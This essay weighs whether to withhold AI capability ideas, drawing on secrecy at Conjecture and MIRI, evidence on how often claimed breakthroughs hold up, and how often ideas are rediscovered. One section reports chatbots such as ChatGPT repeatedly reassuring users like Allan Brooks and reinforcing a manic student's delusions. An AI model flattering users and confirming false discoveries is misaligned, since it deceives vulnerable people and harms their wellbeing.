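The harshest criticism of Conjecture came in 2023, in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. Its two anonymous writers described themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the wider community. They considered most of Conjecture's published research poor, with unclear assumptions and selectively chosen evidence. They thought all of it together would not have met the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than that for a main conference.

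They found the secrecy policy fairly ordinary, similar to how hedge funds and classified projects divide up information, but thought it gave Leahy too much power. Because only he could see everything, other employees could not properly judge the company's strategy or know whether its work was adding to the danger from AI. They also doubted the policy would survive commercial pressure, since Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it.

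Secrecy also made Conjecture's new research hard to assess. In late 2022 the company switched to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build limited systems that reason in human-like ways rather than reaching good answers by alien methods. It withheld details of the plan under its policy and did not answer readers who asked for a concrete research path. The critics suggested that it at least show the details to a few trusted researchers outside the company.

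Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece". It objected to inaccuracies, to criticism of strategies it had already abandoned, and to references to private conversations too vague for it to answer. It had accepted some criticisms of its research, including that its team was inexperienced. The complaint about private conversations was reasonable, because the critics were asking readers to trust unnamed authors with unnamed sources. Readers can more easily check the critics' opinion of the published research, but they can't tell from it whether the hidden research was any better.

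Leahy led Conjecture until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligence. It is unclear whether the secrecy policy is still in force. The policy says who succeeds the coordinator, so under its terms another senior employee should have taken over. But staff were supposed to avoid writing secrets down, so some of what Leahy knew may not be in any document.

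### Secrecy between colleagues

Soares put social strain last on his list of drawbacks, without elaborating. Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes it in detail. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills and shared much of MIRI's social circle. Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to June 2017 and worked on logical induction. She left more than a year before Soares announced the new rule, so her account concerns earlier secrecy.

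By Taylor's account, around the start of 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner, and MIRI became very secretive. Many researchers were working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. MIRI told its researchers not even to ask one another what they were doing, because the question might force someone to reveal that they were on a secret project. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor remembered hearing this rule at a meeting but acknowledged that not everyone remembered it.

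Colleagues also discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, arguing that open discussion would make it come sooner. At the time, she worried for months that she might be destroying everything just by following certain lines of thought. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous the forecasts were.

In October 2017, a few months after leaving, Taylor had a psychotic episode and went into hospital. She asked whether this was surprising after people had encouraged her for more than a year to think that a blog post might destroy the world.

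Soares had reported that secrecy helped MIRI's researchers think freely, while Taylor described nearly the opposite. Both accounts could be accurate. In MIRI's closed rooms, researchers kept secrets from outsiders but could talk to one another. The rule Taylor described kept them from talking to one another, which removed much of the benefit Soares had hoped for.

She later gave another example, recalling that Soares had told her the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already out there and someone only had to put them together. By her account, he would not say how, because it would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out herself. Soares replied that he had not meant to assign this a high probability, and had not thought either of them was likely to produce a workable design.

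Taylor's main objection applies no matter who remembers the conversation correctly. MIRI made extraordinary claims about its own importance and asked staff and donors to act on them. It kept the information they needed to check those claims secret because it considered that information dangerous. It also kept secret the information they needed to check the danger, so they could only trust the leadership or leave.

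Several commenters defended MIRI's rules as normal, since government agencies and military contractors often don't tell employees about their colleagues' projects. One commenter explained that even trustworthy people sometimes make mistakes, and that preventing leaks gets harder very quickly as the risk approaches zero. It is easier to limit how much any one person can give away. Another suggested that a group should set up its rules early, because by the time it knows it has a dangerous secret it may be too late.

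Taylor answered that the rule against asking questions protected almost nothing. It hid who was working on a secret project, but knowing that would hardly help an outsider reconstruct an idea. MIRI could have let people say they were on a secret project without saying which one, as Conjecture's policy, published the following year, did. Taylor also suspected that rules like MIRI's served to control people by isolating them, but the rule she described could just as easily have been a clumsy precaution.

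Military practice also has drawbacks. A commenter who had done classified work for an American company had the strong impression that anyone who reported a mental health or money problem risked losing their security clearance. Employees therefore had good reason to hide such problems until they became serious. Taylor recalled that the closest MIRI came to looking after her in this respect was referring her to someone for advice on coping with secrecy, but she did not take up the offer.

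The fiercest argument was over what had caused Taylor's illness. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that she had left out an important influence, her circle of friends, who he said regarded ordinary institutions as corrupt, encouraged distrust of MIRI and promoted psychedelic drugs. He blamed this circle more than MIRI, though he admitted he lacked hard evidence for all of his points. Taylor had already written that psychedelics were involved. She answered that she had taken them before she knew the circle's central figure well, and that MIRI's leaders and the situation there had contributed more than that man had. Alexander then agreed that the circle's influence was not the only cause, but thought it might have contributed.

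Soares wrote that many of Taylor's claims seemed to have some truth but to be "weirdly distorted". Her case alone can't show how much each influence mattered or how often secrecy of this kind makes people ill. But her description of the daily strain is credible even if the strain didn't cause her illness, because Conjecture expected much the same strain among its own staff.

In notes accompanying its policy, Conjecture warned employees that keeping their work secret could take an emotional toll. Most of them were young and many had moved from abroad, so they spent their time mainly with colleagues, who mostly talked about work. Conjecture considered making sure that everyone had at least one project that wasn't secret, and giving each secret team a trusted supporter who knew the work only in outline. It did not promise to do either, but two employees volunteered to listen to people's concerns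 in confidence. Conjecture also had a practical reason to offer support, since it thought a stressed or isolated person was more likely to leak.

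## How often a private breakthrough is real

Nobody can count the withheld breakthroughs that were real, because the people who withhold them reveal too little. The best substitute is the record of ideas that researchers have tested, which gives a rough starting estimate of P(right), the chance that an idea works.

### Ideas before and after testing

Someone with an untested secret idea has only an opinion about how it would go. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how good such opinions are. They recruited 43 experienced researchers to carry out research proposals that experts had already rated, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by an AI agent. Each recruit chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea within it. The recruits could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Another 58 experts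 then reviewed the code and short papers without knowing whether a person or an AI had thought of the idea.

After testing, the average overall rating on a ten-point scale fell from 4.6 to 4.0 for the human ideas and from 5.4 to 3.4 for the AI's. The AI's ideas worked much less well than experts had expected, and their average effectiveness rating fell from 6.0 to 4.1. For the human ideas that rating stayed at 4.8, so the experts' predictions were roughly right on average. But the experts were bad at telling which ideas would do well, since ratings before and after testing were only weakly related in most cases. The AI ideas rated most exciting before testing tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterwards.

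Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed the method would work and considered how interesting that would be, while those who saw results noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely beat a simple alternative.

All the ideas were about prompting, or how to instruct a language model, and nobody had picked them out as possible breakthroughs. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than current models, so its scores are a poor guide to what AI can come up with now. The human results are more relevant, but they may give too favorable a picture of someone with a secret idea, because the raters were judging ideas that weren't their own, while that person is usually judging their own.

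A successful experiment by the inventor is not enough to show that a breakthrough is real either. By 2021 researchers had published many changes to the transformer, but developers had adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) investigated why by rebuilding more than 40 of the changes in one shared codebase and comparing them with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been invented in that same codebase. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the rebuilt versions for mistakes. The six who replied all confirmed that their techniques had been built correctly.

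Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, got much the same answer with newer ideas and bigger models. They tested 19 changes, nearly all of which came with a published claim of improvement. They trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters with each change and scored it on 12 tests of language and reasoning. After correcting for the likelihood that some changes would look good by luck, they found that two clearly helped and five clearly did harm. Training with one of the two helpful changes then broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The other, a small change to how the model divides its attention among words, had raised the average score at 1.2 billion parameters from 48.3% to 49.2%.

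One success in 19 is about 5%, the same as the sceptical outsider's figure for P(right) in the earlier example. The test was harsh in that Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for every change instead of tuning each one. A method from the developer of the Kimi models lost six points, and it might have done better with other settings. But the test was also lenient, because every idea in it, unlike one that exists only in a notebook, had already done well enough in somebody's experiments to be worth publishing.

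Even a researcher who tests a secret idea privately can measure the wrong thing. Researchers often judge a change by validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. One change that Zhao and colleagues tried made the loss only 2.4% worse than normal but lowered the score on the 12 tests by 16 percentage points.

### Real gains that shrink

Better optimizers would be very valuable to AI developers. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a network's parameters at each step of training, and a good one produces an equally good model with less computation. AdamW has been the standard for years, although researchers have repeatedly reported that rival optimizers train 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

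*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, carefully tuning each one. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best was only about 1.1 times as fast.

Many of the larger claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Several inventors had used settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing just one of those settings, the learning rate, could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the model. An inventor who left it alone could therefore credit a new optimizer with a twofold speedup that tuning AdamW would have given without it. Stopping the comparison early could also mislead, because the ranking of optimizers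 sometimes changes near the end of training, when the learning rate comes down.

Someone working alone can easily make these mistakes and has nobody to point them out. Still, the best of the new optimizers did beat AdamW. The formula for expected acceleration treats an idea as either right or wrong, but many ideas are right and help much less than their inventors think. A speedup that drops from 2 times to 1.1 times has lost nine-tenths of the gain. If the confident holder in the earlier example had also overestimated the effect tenfold, the 13 days left after a critic's correction would shrink to little more than one.

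Careful testing can leave the answer unsettled too. Muon was among the best optimizers in Wen and colleagues' tests, but a rival benchmark by Semenov and colleagues put two others ahead of it. Wen and colleagues thought the difference came largely from how much text each group's models processed between adjustments. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons when both had the same amount of data, but AdamW was ahead on language models when both had the same training time. Muon's calculations took up more than half the training time in that set-up, whereas Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that got the overhead of such optimizers below 10%.

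In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared models after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. Given enough pre-training data, models pre-trained with AdamW outperformed those pre-trained with Muon. The larger the model, the less data per parameter it took for AdamW to overtake Muon. Muon has been public since 2024 and many people have tested it, yet specialists are still working out when it helps. Someone keeping such an idea secret, with only a few rented processors, could not expect to find all this out alone.

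### Why secrecy makes people overconfident

Even good judges of ideas who think they have a breakthrough will often be wrong, because breakthroughs are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a promising idea, that ten of the ideas are breakthroughs, and that everyone has a 90% chance of judging their own idea correctly. Nine people will rightly believe they have a breakthrough and 99 will wrongly believe it, so only about 8% of those who believe it are right.

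If each believer shows the idea to an independent critic with equally good judgment, and drops it if the critic rejects it, about 45% of the surviving ideas are real. Repeating this with a second critic raises the share to 88%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what a secretive person loses by not having critics. People are also more likely to withhold an idea if they think it is powerful, so the withheld ideas will include many that their inventors have badly overestimated. Even Leahy, who later ran Conjecture's secrecy policy, had as a student withheld a copy of GPT-2 that turned out to be much weaker than the original.

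After Random Developer hinted at an idea under *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one reader wrote, "If you explained the idea, we could shoot it down!" Another wanted at least a date by which Random Developer would accept that the prediction had failed. Random Developer had already said that they had become less worried about AI before and could again, but that 2028 was a terrible year to do so. They expected the next few years to look much the same whether AI was heading for disaster or fizzling out.

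Another comment in the thread, apparently also by Random Developer, contains predictions that are easier to check. Its writer expected language models "as we know them now" to stall before 2028, if they hadn't already. The writer also predicted that the missing piece would raise the cost of training and running them by less than a factor of ten, and that once somebody published it convincingly, the chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence within ten years would be over 80%. Models have improved a lot since then, which counts against a stall. But developers have also changed their methods, so a defender of the prediction could say that the developers had found the missing piece. The predictions that Random Developer wrote down and stored might settle this if they were public.

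Val observed that people on LessWrong had feared AGI was one or two clever ideas away for as long as Val had been there. A reader answered that the transformer may well have been one of those ideas, so someone who guessed two in 2010 and one in 2025 could have been right both times. Even if an idea is missing, any particular person may not have found it. Random Developer had a few candidates in mind, and if only one insight was missing, at most one of them could be that insight.

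Beginners find it especially hard to judge their own ideas, because they don't yet know what others have tried. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a LessWrong post about aligning AI built with current methods, urged researchers to imagine the worst possible use of their work before publishing it, and suggested following something like Conjecture's policy for ideas that might do harm. The author kept the post online but later added a note saying they endorsed it less strongly and had been "simply too new to the field" to tell how dangerous a piece of research might be. They still opposed publishing research that blatantly advances capabilities, but thought that trying never to advance them, even indirectly, had held back their own progress.

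The author credited this change of mind to a comment by the alignment researcher Neel Nanda. Nanda thought that newcomers wildly overestimate the harm of publishing, which makes them anxious and more likely to leave the field. In his view, they find it exciting to think their work matters to alignment, but they are very likely to be wrong, and they improve by being wrong repeatedly.

At the time, the author objected that publishing can't be undone, and that a quick assessment would tell beginners whether to consult someone more experienced before publishing. Nanda answered that almost no internet comment can be undone, and that irreversibility matters only if the harm is likely to be large. He also found the assessment's questions ridiculously hard to answer. One commenter believed that alignment researchers may have done great harm by speeding up AI. He or she still agreed with Nanda about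 beginners, and worried more about people who had spent years in the field.

The comment suggests that people who withhold ideas aren't all naive. An experienced researcher is more likely than a beginner to have an idea worth withholding, so Random Developer's job is a reason to take their claim more seriously. But it isn't enough reason to believe the claim, since experienced researchers also invented the optimizers and transformer changes that disappointed.

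### Chatbots and imaginary discoveries

Someone who won't tell other people about an idea can still discuss it with a chatbot. In 2025, chatbots persuaded some people that they had made major discoveries.

The best-known case is Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto. Hill and Freedman (2025) described his case in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*. Brooks spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT, and came to believe he had found a mathematical theory that could break encryption and make objects levitate. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the theory was real, and it always reassured him. According to a reprint of the article in DT Next, he had no history of mental illness.

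Brooks contacted authorities in the United States and Canada to warn them of a threat to computer security. He later told Michigan Public (2026) that he had become like a mad scientist in a film, trying to warn people about "something that doesn't exist". He began to have doubts when nobody responded. He then put ChatGPT's claims to Google's Gemini and eventually got the reply that they were impossible. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks is now suing OpenAI.

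Another man told Michigan Public that he had tried to hide his work with ChatGPT from OpenAI because he feared the company would shut it down. He described it as "a top secret mission between me and the bot". But OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own systems, so his messages were going to the company anyway. Anyone who asks a commercial chatbot to check an idea for making AI more capable is also sending that idea to an AI developer.

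*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026), a psychiatric case report, describes a student in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians before voluntarily entering a psychiatric ward. Seven months after his discharge he had no symptoms and was working full-time. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, but mania often first appears at about his age, so this one case can't prove that ChatGPT caused his mania.

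Few people who withhold AI ideas are in a state like this, and nothing suggests that Random Developer is. Brooks's mistake is relevant because he did look for criticism, but he asked a chatbot, and chatbots tend to agree with their users, especially late in a long conversation. In the example with 1,000 ideas, if a critic approves nine-tenths of all ideas, good or bad, the share of real ones among those approved is still 8%, but the people who believe in them now think somebody has checked.

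eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, offers people in this position a way to check. The LessWrong essay lists some warning signs. The person has usually had a long conversation with a chatbot that confirmed the breakthrough, and has published no peer-reviewed research in the area. The chatbot may have praised their brilliance or assured them that they aren't crazy. Words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent" often turn up. eggsyntax recommends three steps:

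1. Give a written account of the idea to a leading AI model that has no memory of earlier conversations. Don't say whose idea it is, because models often flatter the person who asks. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and don't take a critical answer back to the first chatbot to be talked out of it.
2. Turn the idea into a specific prediction with numbers, register the prediction and the planned analysis in advance, and run an experiment that would expose the idea if it were false.
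3. Write the shortest and clearest account possible, link to the evidence, and ask other people for feedback.

A commenter objected to the second step because plenty of good science begins without a hypothesis or leaves the experiment to someone else. The commenter would instead ask whether people know the current state of their field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that people fooled by a chatbot would take any exception to mean that their own ideas didn't need testing.

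Someone with a capability insight could follow much of this advice without publishing anything. They could do the first step on their own computer with a freely downloadable model, so that no company sees the idea, and keep the predictions for the second step in a private file. They couldn't take the third step, so they would have to stop at a test they had designed and interpreted themselves, unless they found an outsider they trusted to check it.

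Uncertainty about whether an idea is any good can keep someone quiet. One reader of eggsyntax's essay recognised many of its warning signs in their own project and felt crushed, but half convinced themselves that the essay didn't apply to them. They wouldn't post their ideas publicly in case the ideas were good, and the experts they wrote to never answered. They eventually decided to write a paper for peer review, since a reviewer would at least have to read it.

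When another reader doubted that anyone in this situation had a real discovery, eggsyntax replied that judges in blind tests had rated AI ideas as highly as human ones. Si and colleagues' experiment is a reason to put little trust in such ratings, because its AI ideas lost their lead over the human ones once people carried them out. But AI systems have improved greatly since then and have made real discoveries, so a chatbot's involvement is weaker evidence against an idea than it was in 2025, though there is as much reason as before to test the idea.

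### Outsiders who were right

Outsiders sometimes find things that the large companies have missed. Keller Jordan and a few collaborators developed the optimizer Muon outside the largest AI companies, and Jordan described it on a personal blog in 2024. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 have since used Muon in pre-training, and the developer of Kimi K2 used a variant. The claimed twofold gain was probably too high, but these companies would not have spent large training budgets on Muon unless they thought it useful.

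In June 2023, a Reddit user called bloc97 posted a small change to the code of Llama, Meta's family of language models, that let existing models handle much longer texts without further training. bloc97 and several collaborators developed this line of work into a method called YaRN, which DeepSeek later used in its V3 model.

In both cases the inventors had working code that strangers could run within days. If Jordan or bloc97 had kept their code private and only hinted at a discovery, they would have looked like everyone else who hints at one. Their success is a good reason not to dismiss people for being outsiders, but it isn't evidence for ideas that nobody has tried.

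An untested idea that a knowledgeable person believes would bring a large gain probably has about a 5% chance of being right, and even that may be generous. If the idea has beaten a well-tuned baseline in a private experiment, a much higher estimate is justified, though the gain would probably still shrink on larger models. The estimate should be far lower for someone with no experience in the field and no results.

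### The botulinum toxin of 2013

A discovery can also be real but less dangerous than its finders fear. In 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of California's public health department, reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism produced what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in about 40 years. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat botulism with antibodies against particular types of the toxin, and the existing treatments did not seem to work well against the new one. Barash, Arnon and their colleagues therefore published their findings without the toxin's genetic sequence, which might have helped someone produce it. They planned to withhold the sequence until an effective treatment was available.

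The bacteria also produced an ordinary type B toxin, and the first tests had used a mixture of the two. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied the strain and found that the supposed new type was a hybrid, with parts resembling types A and F, and that existing antitoxin against type A neutralised it. Later tests on the purified toxin confirmed this, although neutralising it took considerably more antibody than neutralising ordinary type A. The toxin was still extremely poisonous, but a treatment already existed.

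The sequence was public by 2015. Barash and Arnon were specialists with a real organism in their laboratory, and their decision was reasonable on the evidence they had. They were still wrong about the main reason for secrecy, and correcting the mistake depended on other laboratories being able to examine the bacteria.

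## How soon someone else finds the same idea

Keeping an idea secret delays AI only until developers find it for themselves. In the formula for expected acceleration, P(new) is the chance that the idea is new, and D is how long developers would take to find it. The confident holder put these at 90% and two years, and the sceptical outsider at 30% and about six months. Both terms depend on how many people are searching and how hard the idea is to find.

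### A simple model

Suppose M research groups are searching independently in the right area, and each finds the idea at an average rate of λ per year. The average wait until one of them finds it is then 1/(Mλ) years. With 20 groups and λ = 0.05, the average wait is one year. If total search effort rises tenfold, the wait drops to about five weeks.

The actual wait can be much shorter or longer than the average. The chance that nobody has found the idea after t years is e^(−Mλt). If the average wait is one year, there is a 22% chance that somebody finds the idea within three months and a 14% chance that nobody has found it after two years.

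The same formula gives P(new), the chance that nobody else found the idea before the holder did. An idea usually becomes findable at some point, perhaps when someone publishes a result it builds on, or when computing gets cheap enough to test it. If that happened s years before the holder thought of the idea, P(new) is e^(−Mλs).

A holder therefore can't choose P(new) and D separately. The confident holder's estimates, a 90% chance of being first and an average of two years until someone else finds the idea, are consistent only if the idea had been findable for about 11 weeks. If it had been findable for two years, a 90% chance of being first would mean that other people need another 19 years on average to find it. The outsider's estimates fit an idea that had been findable for about seven months.

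Holders rarely know M or λ, but how they found the idea is a clue. Someone who found it in a weekend with ordinary tools should expect other people to find it too, while someone who needed a rare combination of skills has more reason to expect a long wait. If a holder thinks the average wait is equally likely to be one year or 19, the overall average is ten years, and 9.5 of those come from the 19-year case, in which nobody else is close.

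### When several people have the idea

The next person to find the idea may also keep quiet. If N people have it and each independently publishes with probability p, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five people and a 20% chance each, that is 67%, even though each person will probably stay silent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a general problem of this kind. Several people who all want the common good could each take a step that affects everyone. Each estimates its value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who badly overestimates the benefits. If the step is harmful by an amount equal to the typical size of the errors, one person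 acting alone would take it about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one takes it is about half.

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would.

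Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. Talking to the others would help, but they may not know who the others are, and whether to tell them the idea may itself be in dispute. A person can instead assume that they are the most optimistic member of the group, and publish only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm by a larger margin than they would otherwise require. They can also imagine a vote among everyone able to publish, and publish only if they expect a majority in favour. Someone with a secret idea could do either without contacting anybody, though they would have to guess how many others have it.

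The unilateralist's curse also makes a useful step less likely when any one person can block it, as any project member could under Conjecture's rule that everyone on a project had to agree to a release.

Some writers doubt that the unilateralist's curse is a serious problem. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more generally. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. But publishing an AI idea is harder to undo than most actions, and a researcher who wrongly stays silent can still publish later.

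AI companies can use an idea without publishing it. Suppose only four of the 20 groups in the model would publish. On average, the first of the 20 groups finds the idea after one year, but the first publication appears after five. If the other 16 groups are AI developers, the idea will probably be in use long before the public hears of it. A researcher who has seen nothing in print for two years therefore can't conclude that nobody else has found the idea.

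### Multiple discovery in science

In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1961) proposed that every scientific discovery is in principle a multiple, meaning that several people make it or would have made it. On this view, discoveries that only one person makes are the ones that need a special explanation. Merton's examples included Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many findings unpublished. Other scientists later made many of the same discoveries without knowing of his work (*Classics in Historiography of Science*).

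Famous cases such as those of Cavendish or Darwin and Wallace can't show how often people find the same idea independently, because nobody lists the ideas that only one person had. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project. If they were halfway through those projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one team working on them independently. For American patents, the figure was only about 0.02%.

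Clancy then asks what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. In the model above, a rate of 2.5% a year means an average wait of 40 years.

These figures, which would make secrecy very effective, are for typical research, and people search harder for things they expect to be important. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the rate of rediscovery rose in proportion, which is a crude assumption, an average wait of 40 years would fall to under ten months. Clancy suggests 10% a year as a possible rate for important papers, which would leave a 12% chance that nobody finds the result within 20 years.

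Ideas are therefore most likely to stay undiscovered when their importance becomes obvious only afterwards. For example, Soviet and American mathematicians were partly isolated from each other during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact became easier, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

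Random Developer's candidate capability insights were the kind that people find quickly, because several groups were already working on them. A strange idea that looks useless until someone tries it could stay secret for much longer.

### Software flaws that two people find

Governments that discover a security flaw in software face a similar choice. They can report it so the developer can fix it, or keep it secret and use it to break into computers. The case for secrecy is much weaker if a criminal is likely to find the same flaw soon, so researchers have tried to measure how often this happens. Two studies from 2017 produced very different estimates.

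*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws, mostly serious ones in widely used software. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it, or if one reported it and the developer had found it internally. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered. The paper's original version had put the rate at 15–20% within a year, but Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the duplicate reports for the Chrome browser came from Google's own automated tests or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

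In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) studied 207 flaws that a private research group had found and exploited between 2002 and 2016. Ablon called the group BUSBY and described it as a stand-in for a national government. The study examined how many of the flaws other people had also found and made public.

| | Within three months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's private flaws (Ablon) | 0.87% | 5.7% |
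| Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 20.2% | 21.9% |

At three months, the Android rate is more than 20 times BUSBY's. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that somebody had reported, often where many people were looking and companies paid for reports. BUSBY's flaws were ones that skilled attackers had managed to keep and use. If a rival government had found one and also kept it secret, Ablon could not have known. Herr and colleagues could usually count a second report only until the developer released a fix, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that. This makes their rediscoveries look quicker and probably leaves out many later ones.

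BUSBY's flaws are the better comparison for a withheld AI idea, because their finders were trying to keep them secret. They stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about 1.5 years, and a quarter stayed unknown for more than 9.5. If flaws were discovered at a constant rate with the same average, those two figures would be 2.0 and 9.6 years, so a constant rate fits fairly well. More flaws became public early than it predicts, perhaps because some were easier to find than others.

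The model fits some cases badly. A flaw called Heartbleed went unnoticed for years in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, until two groups found it within days of each other in 2014. That would have been a remarkable coincidence if the chance of discovery had been the same every week. More likely, people had started looking in different places or had new tools. New ideas in AI may come in similar bursts, since researchers read the same papers and get access to new models at about the same time.

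A software flaw is also easier to confirm than an AI idea. Anyone can examine the code, and testing an attack shows clearly whether it works. Someone who independently thinks of a new training method may abandon it after one badly tuned experiment, and so not rediscover it in any useful sense.

### Public-key cryptography

Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography years before academics did. It lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over a tapped line. Each person publishes a key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps a private key that unlocks it.

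At the British intelligence agency GCHQ, James Ellis worked out that public-key encryption was possible, Clifford Cocks found a practical version, and Malcolm Williamson found another. O'Reilly dates Ellis's internal report to 1970, Cocks's to 1973, and Williamson's to 1974 and 1976. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA, which is close to Cocks's system. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work. GCHQ did not reveal it until 1997, and Diffie accepted that the agency had invented the idea in parallel, as Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported.

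GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, but this delayed its public invention by at most six. A few academics with no access to classified work reinvented the practical systems between two and four years after GCHQ, at a time when hardly anyone outside government studied cryptography.

The academics also saw more uses for the idea than GCHQ had. Schneier, a cryptographer who co-wrote *Taking Stock*, wrote in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) that GCHQ had not thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Nor had it seen public-key cryptography as a way for large numbers of strangers to exchange keys. Schneier attributed this to the military's needs, which differ from those of businesses and ordinary people. A researcher who keeps an AI idea secret may likewise miss its most important use, and someone who rediscovers the idea could then do more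 with it than the researcher expected.

GCHQ kept its discovery secret because, as Ellis explained in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, cryptography is most valuable when potential adversaries know as little about it as possible. The agency was not trying to prevent a catastrophe. The case is also unusual because the agency eventually published its internal papers. An agency has less reason to reveal a discovery that nobody else has made, so the known cases probably make rediscovery look more common than it is.

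### Reasoning models after o1

The best-known recent case in AI began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said it had trained o1's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It also showed that o1 did better with more of this training and more time to reason. But it did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

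Ten weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model, and Alibaba, also Chinese, followed about a week after that. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download. R1 scored about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek explained the method in an accompanying paper. It had trained an early version, R1-Zero, by having an ordinary language model practise on problems whose answers a computer could check. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and a simple format, and the model's reasoning grew longer as training went on. DeepSeek had also tried two more complicated approaches, scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, but neither worked well enough.

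Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Just over four months had passed since OpenAI previewed o1, so four months might seem a reasonable estimate of D for a major capability insight.

The gap between the releases of o1 and R1 could be too short or too long as an estimate of how soon someone else finds the same idea. It could be too short because OpenAI had the idea before it released o1 in September 2024. In November 2023, Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff believed a project called Q\* might be a breakthrough. If Q\* was an early form of the work that led to o1, as many people think, about 14 months passed between that report and R1.

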